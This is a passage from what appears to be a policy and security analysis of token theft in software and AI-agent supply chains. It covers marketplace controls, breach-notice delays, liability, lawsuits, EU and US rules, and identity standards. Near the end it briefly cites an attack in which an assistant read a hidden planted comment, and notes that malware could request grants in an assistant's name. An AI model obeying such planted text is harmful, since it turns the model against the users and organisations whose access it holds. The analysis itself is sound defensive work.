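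SugarCRM's *SugarOutfitters ISV Agreement* covers subcontractors hired by developers who build on its customer database: "any breach by an Approved Contractor will be deemed a breach by Developer". SugarCRM can then hold the developer responsible without pursuing a contractor it may not know. But the rule doesn't make the contractor more careful, so a buyer also needs to know who the contractors are. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* mentions that another company's service helped its agents act in users' applications, but doesn't name that company.

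In the same statement, Context.ai says the breach didn't affect its product for businesses, which runs in the customer's own environment. A buyer could insist on this approach to storage, but would then be responsible for running and securing the software.

### What app marketplaces require

A marketplace can impose security terms on every app it lists. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave companies that sell apps for its platform until 11 May 2026 to adopt four controls. The rules apply once more than two customers use an app in their live accounts. They would have helped against the Drift thefts to varying degrees:

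- Proof at login: an app that exchanges a one-time login code for a token must prove that it started that login. This would have made no difference, because the intruder stole tokens that Salesforce had already issued.
- Rotation: each use of a refresh token produces a new one and cancels the old one, so a stolen copy stops working when the real app next refreshes. If the thief refreshes first, the real app's attempt fails, which Salesforce tells developers can be a sign of theft.
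- Idle limit: a refresh token expires if nobody uses it for 30 days. This could protect a former customer who forgot to disconnect the app. It does little for a current one, because each use restarts the 30 days.
- Approved addresses: Salesforce refuses to renew a token if the request comes from outside the app's own list of at most 256 internet addresses. This looks the most useful of the four, since the intruder worked from rented servers and Tor. But the list governs renewals, so a stolen access token could still work elsewhere until it expired, and an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might have had an approved address.

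None of the four narrows what a token can read. An app with permission to export every support ticket would keep it.

Developers certify their own compliance, but Salesforce's system then locks the controls so nobody can switch them off, which makes the controls more dependable than a written promise. An app that misses the deadline risks removal from the marketplace or suspension of its connection to Salesforce.

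The deadline seems to have been flexible. Lightico, a software supplier, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the controls by 25 June and allow no extension. Docusign (2026), which sells electronic signatures, was still rolling out the controls in early August. Salesforce may not have wanted to disconnect a large supplier from the customers the rule was meant to protect.

Other marketplaces require less or require it at a different time. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for public apps April 1, 2026* requires expiring tokens only for public apps created from that date, so older apps can keep tokens that never expire. HubSpot may require questionnaires, assessments or certificates before it admits an app, but these give a buyer little evidence of the app's security two years later. Salesforce's marketplace terms partly address this by requiring a partner to submit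 its product for another review within 15 days of certain changes.

A marketplace listing may come with no guarantee that an application is secure. Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) states that the company "makes no guarantees regarding the quality or security of any Partner Application", even one it has reviewed, and leaves the evaluation to customers. The disclaimer is understandable because Salesforce can't inspect every partner's servers, but customers can't inspect them either. One version of Salesforce's customer contract also lists outside applications, along with floods and earthquakes, as causes of downtime beyond the company's control.

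### Three notices of 72 hours

Suppose an integration broker holds tokens for the appliance firm's assistant, and those tokens can reach the hotel chain's records. Three contracts link the broker to the hotel chain: the broker's with the assistant's vendor, the vendor's with the appliance firm, and the appliance firm's with the hotel chain. Each allows 72 hours to pass on news of a breach, and every company uses the full time:

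3 × 72 hours = 216 hours, or nine days

All three companies have kept to their contracts. If the broker had to notify every affected party directly within 72 hours, the hotel chain would hear six days sooner.

| Who hears | Notice passed along the chain | Direct notice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's vendor | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Appliance firm | 144 hours | 72 hours |
| Hotel chain | 216 hours | 72 hours |

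To match this by passing the news along, each contract could allow at most 24 hours. The wait can also be longer than nine days, because a clause may start the clock only once a company has confirmed that the breach affects its own customers. If the vendor and the appliance firm each take two days to confirm this, the hotel chain waits 13 days.

Direct notice is difficult because the broker may not know the hotel chain exists, and the appliance firm may not want to give its customer list to a company it has never dealt with. The contracts could instead require each company to forward the broker's notice unchanged within a few hours and investigate for itself afterwards.

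A public notice can also reach customers without being passed along by each vendor in the chain. One day after Salesloft's notification of 26 August, Mushahwar, McGee and colleagues (2025) warned in *Salesforce Users* that every organisation that used Drift with Salesforce should check for a compromise. But such a notice reaches only people who know they depend on the supplier. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* suggested that everyone else ask any vendor with whom they have exchanged passwords or keys whether it stores them in an application connected to Drift.

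The intruder exported Cloudflare's tickets in just over three minutes, so no realistic notice deadline would have prevented the copying. Early notice mainly protects the keys inside the copied records, and only if recipients know to replace them. Salesloft's first notice told customers to reconnect Drift and didn't mention a theft. A better clause would require the first notice to list the kinds of credential the supplier held, and require recipients to treat them all as stolen until the supplier has evidence that they are safe.

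Salesforce's own terms set no deadline in hours for reporting incidents. Its rules for connected apps require partners to report incidents to its security team "immediately", and its terms of use require customers to report unauthorised access "promptly". A late partner has more room to argue about the meaning of "immediately" than about a 72-hour limit, even though "immediately" sounds stricter. The rule for partners also doesn't oblige them to tell the customers whose records are at risk.

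### Caps, indemnities and insurance

A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other under a contract. Suppliers often set it at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If the appliance firm pays $6,000 a year for its assistant and a breach costs it $50,000, the firm would recover at most $6,000, or 12% of its loss.

Suppliers have a good argument against unlimited liability. Suppose the assistant's vendor has 5,000 such customers, and an intruder takes all their tokens at once:

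- Annual revenue: 5,000 × $6,000 = $30 million
- Customers' losses: 5,000 × $50,000 = $250 million

The losses exceed eight years of the vendor's revenue. A promise to pay them all would bankrupt the vendor and leave its customers to share whatever was left. The vendor also doesn't control how much its customers expose. Cloudflare never asked anyone to paste a key into a support ticket, and it would be odd to price a support service to include the value of every key that someone might paste.

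A low liability cap leaves the vendor with too little reason to protect the tokens it holds, because most of the damage from a breach falls on others. A common compromise is a higher cap for security failures than for ordinary ones. This works well when a breach affects a few customers, but when it affects all of them, the vendor's ability to pay matters more than the cap.

Insurance has the same weakness. If all 5,000 customers claim on a vendor's policy that pays up to $10 million in total, that averages $2,000 each. A buyer who asks for an insurance certificate should check whether the limit applies to each claim or to all claims in a year. The buyer's own policy may be worth more, because it can pay without proof that the supplier was at fault. Policies differ on whether they cover a breach at a supplier's supplier, or at a company the buyer has no contract with.

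An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs, usually when outsiders make a claim against it. If the hotel chain sued the appliance firm over its stolen records, an indemnity from the assistant's vendor could cover the firm's legal fees and any settlement. The buyer needs to check whether the contract's liability cap applies to the indemnity, because $6,000 might cover only a small part of those costs.

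Small buyers can rarely negotiate these terms. Many suppliers offer standard contracts that a customer can only accept or reject as written, and app developers are in much the same position with marketplaces. SugarCRM's agreement, for example, lets the company change the terms at any time at its sole discretion, and treats a developer's continued participation as consent.

Even a larger customer may have no practical alternative to its vendor. According to the allegations summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, a ransomware attack on the payroll company UKG left Aegis Senior Communities without timekeeping and payroll services for almost six weeks. Aegis then paid its staff incorrectly and faced two class actions over wages. The following year it signed another contract with UKG for the same services.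 It later sued UKG, and the court dismissed the case.

A small firm can still choose which permissions to grant, or decide not to connect a product. It also benefits when a marketplace negotiates for all its customers. Customers did not have to ask for Salesforce's four controls, which protect a firm with ten employees as well as one with 10,000.

### When the victim never signed anything

Vercel could not have used any of these clauses against Context.ai. An employee who signs up for a free tool may accept the supplier's standard terms, but nobody at the employer has negotiated or even read them. The owners of the keys in Cloudflare's support tickets were even further removed from the breached company, since their contracts were with Cloudflare and the breach was at Salesloft.

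A platform can partly fill this gap because it has contracts with both the customer and the app's developer. Salesforce's developer terms require companies that distribute an app commercially to enrol it in its partner programme, which brings the app under the programme's security rules. Apps built for a single client are exempt. Salesforce can then enforce those rules for customers who have no agreement with the app's developer. It can also block an app for as long as it likes. IT Brew reports that by February 2026 Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's other products but still barred Drift.

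The customers can't count on this, however. The developer made its promises to Salesforce, so Salesforce decides whether to enforce them, and a customer normally has no right to sue over someone else's contract. Salesforce also has no authority outside its own platform.

Requiring an administrator to approve new apps deals with the problem earlier. In September 2025, Salesforce began blocking apps that a customer's administrator had not installed, as it announced in *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). Most employees can no longer connect such an app themselves. Approval gives someone a chance to ask who the supplier is and what it has agreed to before it holds a token.

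The change has gaps. People who had already authorised an app can generally keep using it, so an administrator has to review existing connections and block the doubtful ones, which ends their sessions at once. Two special permissions also let trusted staff bypass the rule. The change wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts, because clients had deliberately connected the chatbot. Salesforce had also planned to make customers restrict the addresses from which their own users can log in, but it now only recommends this.

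Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* advises companies to block or tightly govern any tool that staff are "just trying". Some employees would probably try these tools on personal accounts instead, where the company can't see them.

### Negligence claims and the lawsuits so far

Someone who has no contract with a supplier can still sue it for negligence. In the United States, they must show that the supplier owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss that the law compensates. This is the most likely route for people at the far end of a supply chain.

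The Drift breach has produced at least one such case. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports a proposed class action against Salesloft and AppFolio in a Georgia federal court on behalf of more than 72,000 people. They had done business with real estate companies that used AppFolio's software, and many had probably never heard of AppFolio or Salesloft. The case doesn't appear to have led to a published ruling yet.

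The plaintiffs may have to overcome the rule that a federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a real injury or faces a sufficiently serious risk of one. In April 2026, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a suit over the theft of about 26,000 people's details from a company that runs cryptocurrency ATMs. The judge found the risk of identity theft too speculative, even though the company had taken more than a year to begin warning people (Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing in data breach* (2026)). But a Montana court found in October 2025 that consumers suing Snowflake had shown enough to continue (Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025)).

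Purely financial losses are also hard to recover. Under the economic loss rule, courts often reject negligence claims for such losses and leave the parties to their contracts. Mealey's *Dismissal Partially Granted In Class Row With Software Company Over Cloud Outage* (2025) reports that a Massachusetts judge applied the rule to health care workers who said they had gone without wages during an outage at the Kronos payroll service. The rule could be especially hard on businesses harmed through a supplier's supplier, with which they have no contract. Their main losses are the cost of replacing keys and the sales they miss meanwhile.

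The long case against Accellion, which sold a file transfer product, shows how little a partial success may be worth. People whose details the product had exposed sued the company, which argued that it had no special relationship with them. In October 2024, a California federal court found that they had plausibly alleged a duty of care, which helps anyone who wants to sue a distant supplier (Inside Class Actions, *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed*, 2024). But in July 2026, more than five years after the first complaint, the judge refused to let the class seek more than nominal damages, a token sum (Grande, *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*, 2026).

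A separate and larger group of lawsuits concerns Salesforce. In these cases, intruders tricked employees of Salesforce's customers, including the insurers Allianz and Farmers, and didn't use Drift's tokens. In December 2025, the federal judges on the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation declined to combine 41 of the cases in their *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025), because the breaches differed in facts such as which employee the intruder had deceived and how that company responded. Claims over the Drift thefts would have more in common, because one break-in at Salesloft exposed every client's account.

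Two Air France customers dropped their suit against the airline in early December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach*, 2025). The claims against Salesforce itself have gone further. A judge consolidated 13 of them in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California*, 2026). In September, a California judge largely refused to dismiss a proposed class action alleging that weaknesses in Salesforce's platform had let the thieves in (Rothauser, *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach*, 2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove this. If they succeed, platforms may find it harder to make customers responsible for checking connected apps.

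## What the law requires along the supply chain

Laws on supply-chain security rarely create duties between companies that have no contract with each other, although they could. Most of the European Union's rules require a company to include certain terms in contracts with its direct suppliers, or to report incidents to an authority and to its own customers. A warning therefore still has to pass from one company to the next. American rules mostly require reports to investors or regulators.

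| EU law | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | Supplying something used in the system | Written agreement; no deadline for reporting breaches | No: from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| DORA, Articles 28 to 30 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Buying a digital service | Checks before signing | Yes, since January 2025 |
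| DORA, Article 19 | The same firms | A major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of discovery | Yes, since January 2025 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Yes, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | An exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
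| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | A personal data breach | 72 hours to the authority; suppliers "without undue delay" | Yes, since 2018 |

### Written agreements under the AI Act

The AI Act's main supply-chain duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used, and the National Law Review lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

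The provider of a high-risk system is roughly the company that sells it under its own name. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider and any company that supplies models, tools, services or components for the system to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, so a provider could reasonably ask for prompt warning of a security breach at a supplier. But the article doesn't mention breaches or set a deadline for reporting them.

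The duty was due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendment also added breaches of this duty to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

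A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider has sold one unit by then, later units of the same model are exempt too. Some providers could therefore sell an unchanged system for years without making such an agreement, although few AI products stay unchanged for long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

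Companies that publish free and open-source tools don't have to make these agreements. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to document their work. The exemption is sensible because a volunteer can't negotiate with everyone who downloads a package, but it covers many packages of the kind that attackers poisoned in 2026. It doesn't apply to general-purpose AI models, even free ones.

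A customer that turns an ordinary AI tool into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original vendor must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the vendor's terms is enough to do this, and many vendors will probably include one.

The think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, the article doesn't make clear whether a provider also needs an agreement with its supplier's supplier, such as a broker that stores tokens for an assistant's vendor.

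### What banks must ask of their suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further in specifying what contracts must contain. Before a bank buys a digital service, it must check the supplier and assess the risks. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the work.

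The bank has to keep a register of all its contracts for digital services, which would be a good place to check whether it used Drift, for instance. But the register could miss a tool that an employee had connected, as Vercel's inventory missed Context.ai.

Every contract must state where the supplier will process and store data, and require the supplier to help with incidents, either free or at a price set in advance. Contracts for critical or important functions must have further terms, including rights to inspect the supplier and a duty on the supplier to report developments that might seriously affect its service. A bank could therefore have strong rights against the company that runs its payments but no guaranteed warning from the supplier of a small AI tool, even if both companies hold customers' data.

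The bank must report a major incident to its financial supervisor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second. If a deadline falls on a weekend, many smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't do this for the first two reports.

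The 24-hour limit doesn't apply if the bank takes more than a day to realise that an incident is major. The bank must then report it within four hours of realising. This is fair to a bank that learns the facts slowly, but it also gives banks an incentive to classify incidents slowly.

### Incident notices under NIS2 and the GDPR

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. It requires organisations to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers, so it doesn't oblige them to inspect a supplier's supplier.

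After a significant incident, an organisation must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. It must also tell customers without undue delay if the incident is likely to disrupt the service. If customers face a significant threat, the organisation must tell them how they can respond.

Because NIS2 is a directive, each country had to write it into national law, and several missed the October 2024 deadline. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments, which have no effect until the Parliament and member states adopt them. Banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead of those in NIS2.

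The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations of any size. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A retailer that collects customers' addresses is a controller, and the company that hosts its customer database is usually a processor. The processor needs the controller's permission to bring in another processor and must impose the same data-protection duties on it by contract. If the second processor fails to meet those duties, the first remains liable to the controller.

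A processor that learns of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The Commission proposed in November 2025 extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

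The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor has told it. A slow processor therefore delays the start of the controller's 72-hour notification deadline. The GDPR doesn't cover the theft of a key unless someone has used it, or probably used it, to reach personal data.

### Reporting flaws and attacks in products

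The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. A manufacturer must notify its national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or a severe incident affects the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

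The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it doesn't do so in time, the response team can tell them itself, which is one of the few ways to warn users when a company stays silent.

Reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) began on 11 September 2026. ENISA's reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report also covers old products, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. Open-source software stewards, the organisations that support free projects used commercially, will have to start reporting later, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

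Suppose the appliance firm sells an oven with a phone app, and the online service behind the app installed the poisoned version of LiteLLM in October. The service would count as part of the oven if the firm had designed the service and the oven needed it for one of its functions. The firm would probably have had 24 hours from learning of the malware to report a severe incident, whether or not LiteLLM's maintainers had to report anything.

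From December 2027, manufacturers must also take care when choosing components, including free ones, and report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer. This complements the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the company that profits from a free package has to check it. But these rules don't require manufacturers to report a stolen key to the company that issued it.

The Act also leaves out many online services. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises guidance that the Commission finalised in 2026, installed apps and browser extensions are products. A service that people use only through a web browser is not a product unless it supports a product's functions. Two AI assistants that hold the same tokens may therefore be subject to different requirements if one is an app and the other is a website.

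### The American rules

The United States has no single equivalent of these laws. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers incidents on a supplier's systems as well as the company's own. But the disclosure goes to investors, and the rule does not apply to a private company such as a small AI vendor.

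A breach can also matter greatly to a customer without being material to the supplier's shareholders. In 2025, banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, partly because public disclosure can help attackers while a company is still responding.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could require much wider reporting. Organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance would have to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. Congress left the details to CISA, and the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. A company should check whether the rule has taken effect before treating these deadlines as binding. The reports would go to CISA, not to other companies in the supply chain.

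Two other kinds of rule do require notice between companies:

- Federal banking regulators require many suppliers of banking services to warn their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted a service, or is likely to disrupt it, for four hours or more. The bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about the most serious incidents. A thief who copies data without interrupting the service may not trigger the supplier's duty.
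- State breach laws generally require a company that holds personal data for another to tell the owner about a theft. The definitions of personal data are often narrower than in the GDPR, so a leaked email thread may not count.

Official action on AI agents in early 2026 was mostly preparatory. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how to secure them. The request may lead to useful guidance, but it imposes no duty on anyone. A California law in force since January requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to warn other affected companies.

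### A start-up, a host, a bank and its customers

Suppose a European start-up with 12 employees sells an AI tool that takes notes in meetings between a bank's advisers and customers. The advisers use it in a web browser. A cloud host with 300 employees runs the start-up's software and stores the key to its database of notes. The start-up manages the database itself elsewhere.

At 9 am on Monday, the host discovers that an intruder has read its customers' stored settings, including the database key. The host tells the start-up at noon on Tuesday. The start-up replaces the key and searches its logs. At 9 am on Friday, it finds that someone has copied the notes and immediately tells the bank.

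| Who must tell whom | Rule | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Host to its national authority | NIS2, if the incident is significant | Tuesday 9 am, then Thursday 9 am |
| Host to start-up | NIS2, if the start-up faces a significant threat it can act on | Without undue delay |
| Start-up to bank | GDPR, once it knows that someone reached personal data | Without undue delay from Friday 9 am |
| Bank to financial supervisor | DORA, if the incident is major | Saturday 9 am at the latest if the bank classifies it within a day; then Tuesday 9 am |
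| Bank to data protection authority | GDPR, unless customers are unlikely to be at risk | Monday 9 am |
| Bank to customers | GDPR, if the risk to them is high; DORA, if a major incident affects their financial interests | Without undue delay |

Everyone may have complied with the law even though the bank learned of the intrusion four days after the host discovered it. A leak from a note-taking tool may also not count as a major incident under DORA, in which case the bank does not have to report it to its supervisor.

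The clearest gap in the law is between Tuesday noon and Friday morning, when the start-up knew that an intruder had the key but not whether anyone had used it. No EU rule clearly required it to tell the bank during that time. The GDPR duty to notify begins when the start-up is reasonably sure that personal data has been breached. NIS2 generally exempts companies this small. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a tool that runs only in a browser, and DORA doesn't require the bank to put notice terms in a contract for a service that isn't critical or important. The bank could still have demanded such terms if it had thought to do so and had the bargaining power.

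If the advisers had installed the tool as an app, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably have closed this gap. Its definition of a severe incident includes one that is capable of harming the product's ability to protect sensitive data. The start-up would have had to send the authorities an early warning by Wednesday noon and inform affected users, without waiting for proof that someone had copied the notes. From the bank's point of view, it makes little sense for these duties to depend on whether the tool was installed, because the notes are the same either way.

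No rule requires the host to warn the bank directly. If the tool also held tokens for the advisers' calendars and those tokens were stolen, nobody would have to tell the calendar provider, although it could cancel them fastest. Composio contacted more than 50 such providers after its breach, but these rules would not generally have required it to.

The AI Act would do little here even after its high-risk duties begin, because a tool that only takes notes is probably not high-risk. If the bank adapted the tool to judge whether customers could repay a loan, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would then need a written agreement with the start-up, and the start-up would have to help the bank comply unless it had ruled out such uses. The bank may also have duties as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Noerr notes that the Commission's guidance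 on that Act covers when banking apps count as products.

### Whether to supervise critical suppliers directly

DORA also lets European authorities supervise some technology companies directly. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets decide which suppliers are critical, based on how many financial firms rely on them, how important those firms are and how hard the suppliers would be to replace. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

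One of the authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes to security or subcontracting. The supplier pays for this oversight through fees. A supplier outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of the decision, or financial firms are no longer allowed to use it.

The main argument for this is that few customers can audit a large cloud provider or make it change its security. One supervisor can inspect once on behalf of all of them. It can also see when many banks depend on the same supplier, which no single bank can. DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a company could qualify for supervision even if few banks are its direct customers.

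Critics can reply that the powers are weaker than they sound. The lead authority can fine a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The fine is at most 1% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months:

1% × (182 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.5% of a year's turnover

Inspecting premises outside the EU also requires the supplier's consent. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can ultimately make banks suspend or stop using that supplier. This is a serious threat, but suppliers are put on the list partly because banks can't easily replace them, so supervisors may hesitate to carry it out.

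Supervision also has drawbacks. Large suppliers can afford compliance staff more easily than their competitors, so the rules might entrench the companies that everyone already depends on. Banks might also check a supervised supplier less carefully because they assume someone else has done so.

A more specific objection is that the list's criteria select the wrong companies for this kind of attack. They are based on what would happen to financial services if a supplier stopped working. If Drift had gone offline for a week, its clients would have lost some sales leads, but the theft of its tokens exposed data at hundreds of companies. Composio, with access to about 1.7 million connections, would probably not have qualified either unless financial firms relied on it for important work.

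Direct supervision therefore seems worthwhile for the largest cloud providers, whose failure would affect almost everyone, but it would need different criteria to cover companies that are dangerous because of the keys they hold. Regulators could count how many outside accounts a company can access. But small vendors can accumulate many keys within months, so an annual list would often be out of date. A general duty to warn customers and the keys' issuers as soon as keys are stolen would cover more of these companies and wouldn't require regular inspections. It would produce some false alarms, but these would usually do less harm than leaving a stolen key active for three days.

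## Shared standards for identity, revocation and warning

Companies could more easily meet a duty to warn the issuers of stolen keys if they had a common way to send the warning. Composio had to contact each provider separately. Some other defences do little unless several companies adopt them. A database provider can't recognise another company's agent if the two companies describe identity differently, and a signal to end a session has no effect on a service that doesn't accept such signals.

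Much of the technical work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, and the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for signing in.

| Measure | What companies have to agree on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining: carrying a user's identity from one company to the next | Whose signatures to accept | Approved by the IETF, awaiting publication |
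| Cross App Access: the employer approves connections between apps | A sign-in service that both apps trust | IETF draft, already in some products |
| Tokens for a single task | How to describe the task | Early proposals |
| Approval demanded by the service that is about to act | How to describe the action, and who may approve it | Early proposal |
| Shared signals that end sessions | The format and delivery of the signals | Final since 2025, but products may not be compatible |

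### Cross App Access, step by step

When an employee connects an assistant to a customer database in the usual way, the two services communicate directly. The employer's identity provider sees the employee sign in to the assistant but not the connection that follows, according to the minutes of an IETF (2025) meeting. Cross App Access sends the request for that connection through the identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) set out the rules in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. Two of the three work for Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity providers and would gain if these had a larger role.

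Suppose that the appliance firm's staff sign in to both the assistant and the database through the firm's identity provider, and that an administrator has allowed the assistant to read complaints on their behalf.

1. The employee signs in to the assistant, and the identity provider gives the assistant a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The assistant sends this statement back and asks for access to the database. The identity provider checks that it issued the statement to this assistant, then applies the administrator's rules. It may approve fewer permissions than the assistant requested.
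3. The identity provider returns a signed grant that names the employee, the assistant, the database provider and the permissions. The grant lasts five minutes in the draft's example.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the database provider's authorisation server and proves its own identity. The server checks the signature, confirms that the grant is addressed to it and names this assistant, and finds the employee's account. It then issues an access token, which lasts 24 hours in the example.
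5. The assistant queries the database with the token.

The database provider keeps control of its own tokens and can refuse a grant or narrow it further. It isn't supposed to issue a refresh token, so the assistant needs a valid grant each time its access token expires. The administrator can therefore cut off access centrally, but not immediately. With the example's lifetimes, if the administrator bars the assistant at noon, it may still hold a grant obtained just beforehand, which it could exchange until 12:05 for a token that expires at 12:05 the next day. That delay is still much shorter than the life of a refresh token that an application can renew indefinitely.

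### Five questions about the scheme

Yang, Xu and colleagues propose judging any defence by the path it targets, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it must trust, and what recovery is still possible if it fails.

| Question | Answer for Cross App Access |
|---|---|
| Which path does it target? | Connections that no administrator approved, and long-lived tokens stored at a supplier |
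| What can it observe? | Each request for a grant, but not what the assistant reads or does afterwards |
| When can it intervene? | Before the first access, and at each new grant |
| What must it trust? | The identity provider and its signing key, the assistant's own credentials, and the database provider's checks |
| What recovery remains? | The identity provider can refuse new grants; tokens already issued work until they expire or the database provider cancels them |

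The scheme is best suited to the kind of mistake that exposed Vercel. If Google had accepted only connections that went through Vercel's identity provider, the employee couldn't have connected Context.ai without an administrator's approval. But Cross App Access adds a controlled way to connect apps without removing the old one. In the draft's AI agent example, the agent falls back on an ordinary consent page if a service doesn't support the scheme. A company therefore has to block ordinary consent as well. Even then, its administrator could approve permissions that are too broad.

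It offers partial protection against stolen tokens. A thief who copied only access tokens would have at most a day to use them. But the supplier may also hold refresh tokens that the identity provider issued at sign-in, and the draft lets identity providers accept these in place of a fresh sign-in. A thief who took them along with the supplier's own credentials could keep requesting grants. An intruder as deep inside a supplier as the one at Drift might well find both. Each request would at least pass through the victim's identity provider, where someone could notice an unfamiliar address and cut off access to every connected service at once. (Drift itself would fit the scheme awkwardly, because it served website visitors when no employee was signed in.)

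Cross App Access offers almost no protection against planted text or poisoned software. In the Azure DevOps attack, the reviewer was a real employee, and an employer could well have approved the assistant, so every check would have passed before the assistant read the hidden comment. Malware inside the assistant could also request grants in the assistant's name. The draft allows permissions more detailed than ordinary scopes, which could limit a token to one project, but someone still has to decide which project each task needs.

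Both apps must also trust the same identity provider. The Identiverse session description *Is IETF’s ID-JAG the AI Agent Identity Solution* warns that this assumption fails in large companies that use several providers. It adds that smaller vendors are often slow to adopt new OAuth features. Slow adoption matters because a small vendor such as Context.ai can hold credentials for much larger companies' systems.

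### Proof of who delegated what

An agent may pass part of its work to another company's agent, which passes it on again. The last company in the chain needs to know whose request it is handling and what that person allowed.

Identity chaining is the general method behind Cross App Access. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an authorisation server in one company signs a grant for its counterpart in another. The second server checks the signature against a public key it already trusts and issues its own token. The same exchange happens at every later boundary.

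Each server may add, remove or change details before it signs. This helps privacy, since a delivery company doesn't need to know an appliance engineer's job title. But a warehouse at the end of the chain then relies on every earlier server having passed on the permissions accurately, because a signature shows which company made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true.

Standards for proving which agent acted are less developed. A Cross App Access grant has an optional field that names an agent separately from the employee it acts for, but the draft doesn't define how to check it. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could pair a real employee's token with an unrelated agent's to obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. In June 2026, McGuinness, one of those colleagues, proposed a partial solution in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token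 Exchange*. It uses a short-lived signed token that carries evidence of the chain of delegation, mainly for services that share an identity provider.

### Tokens for one task

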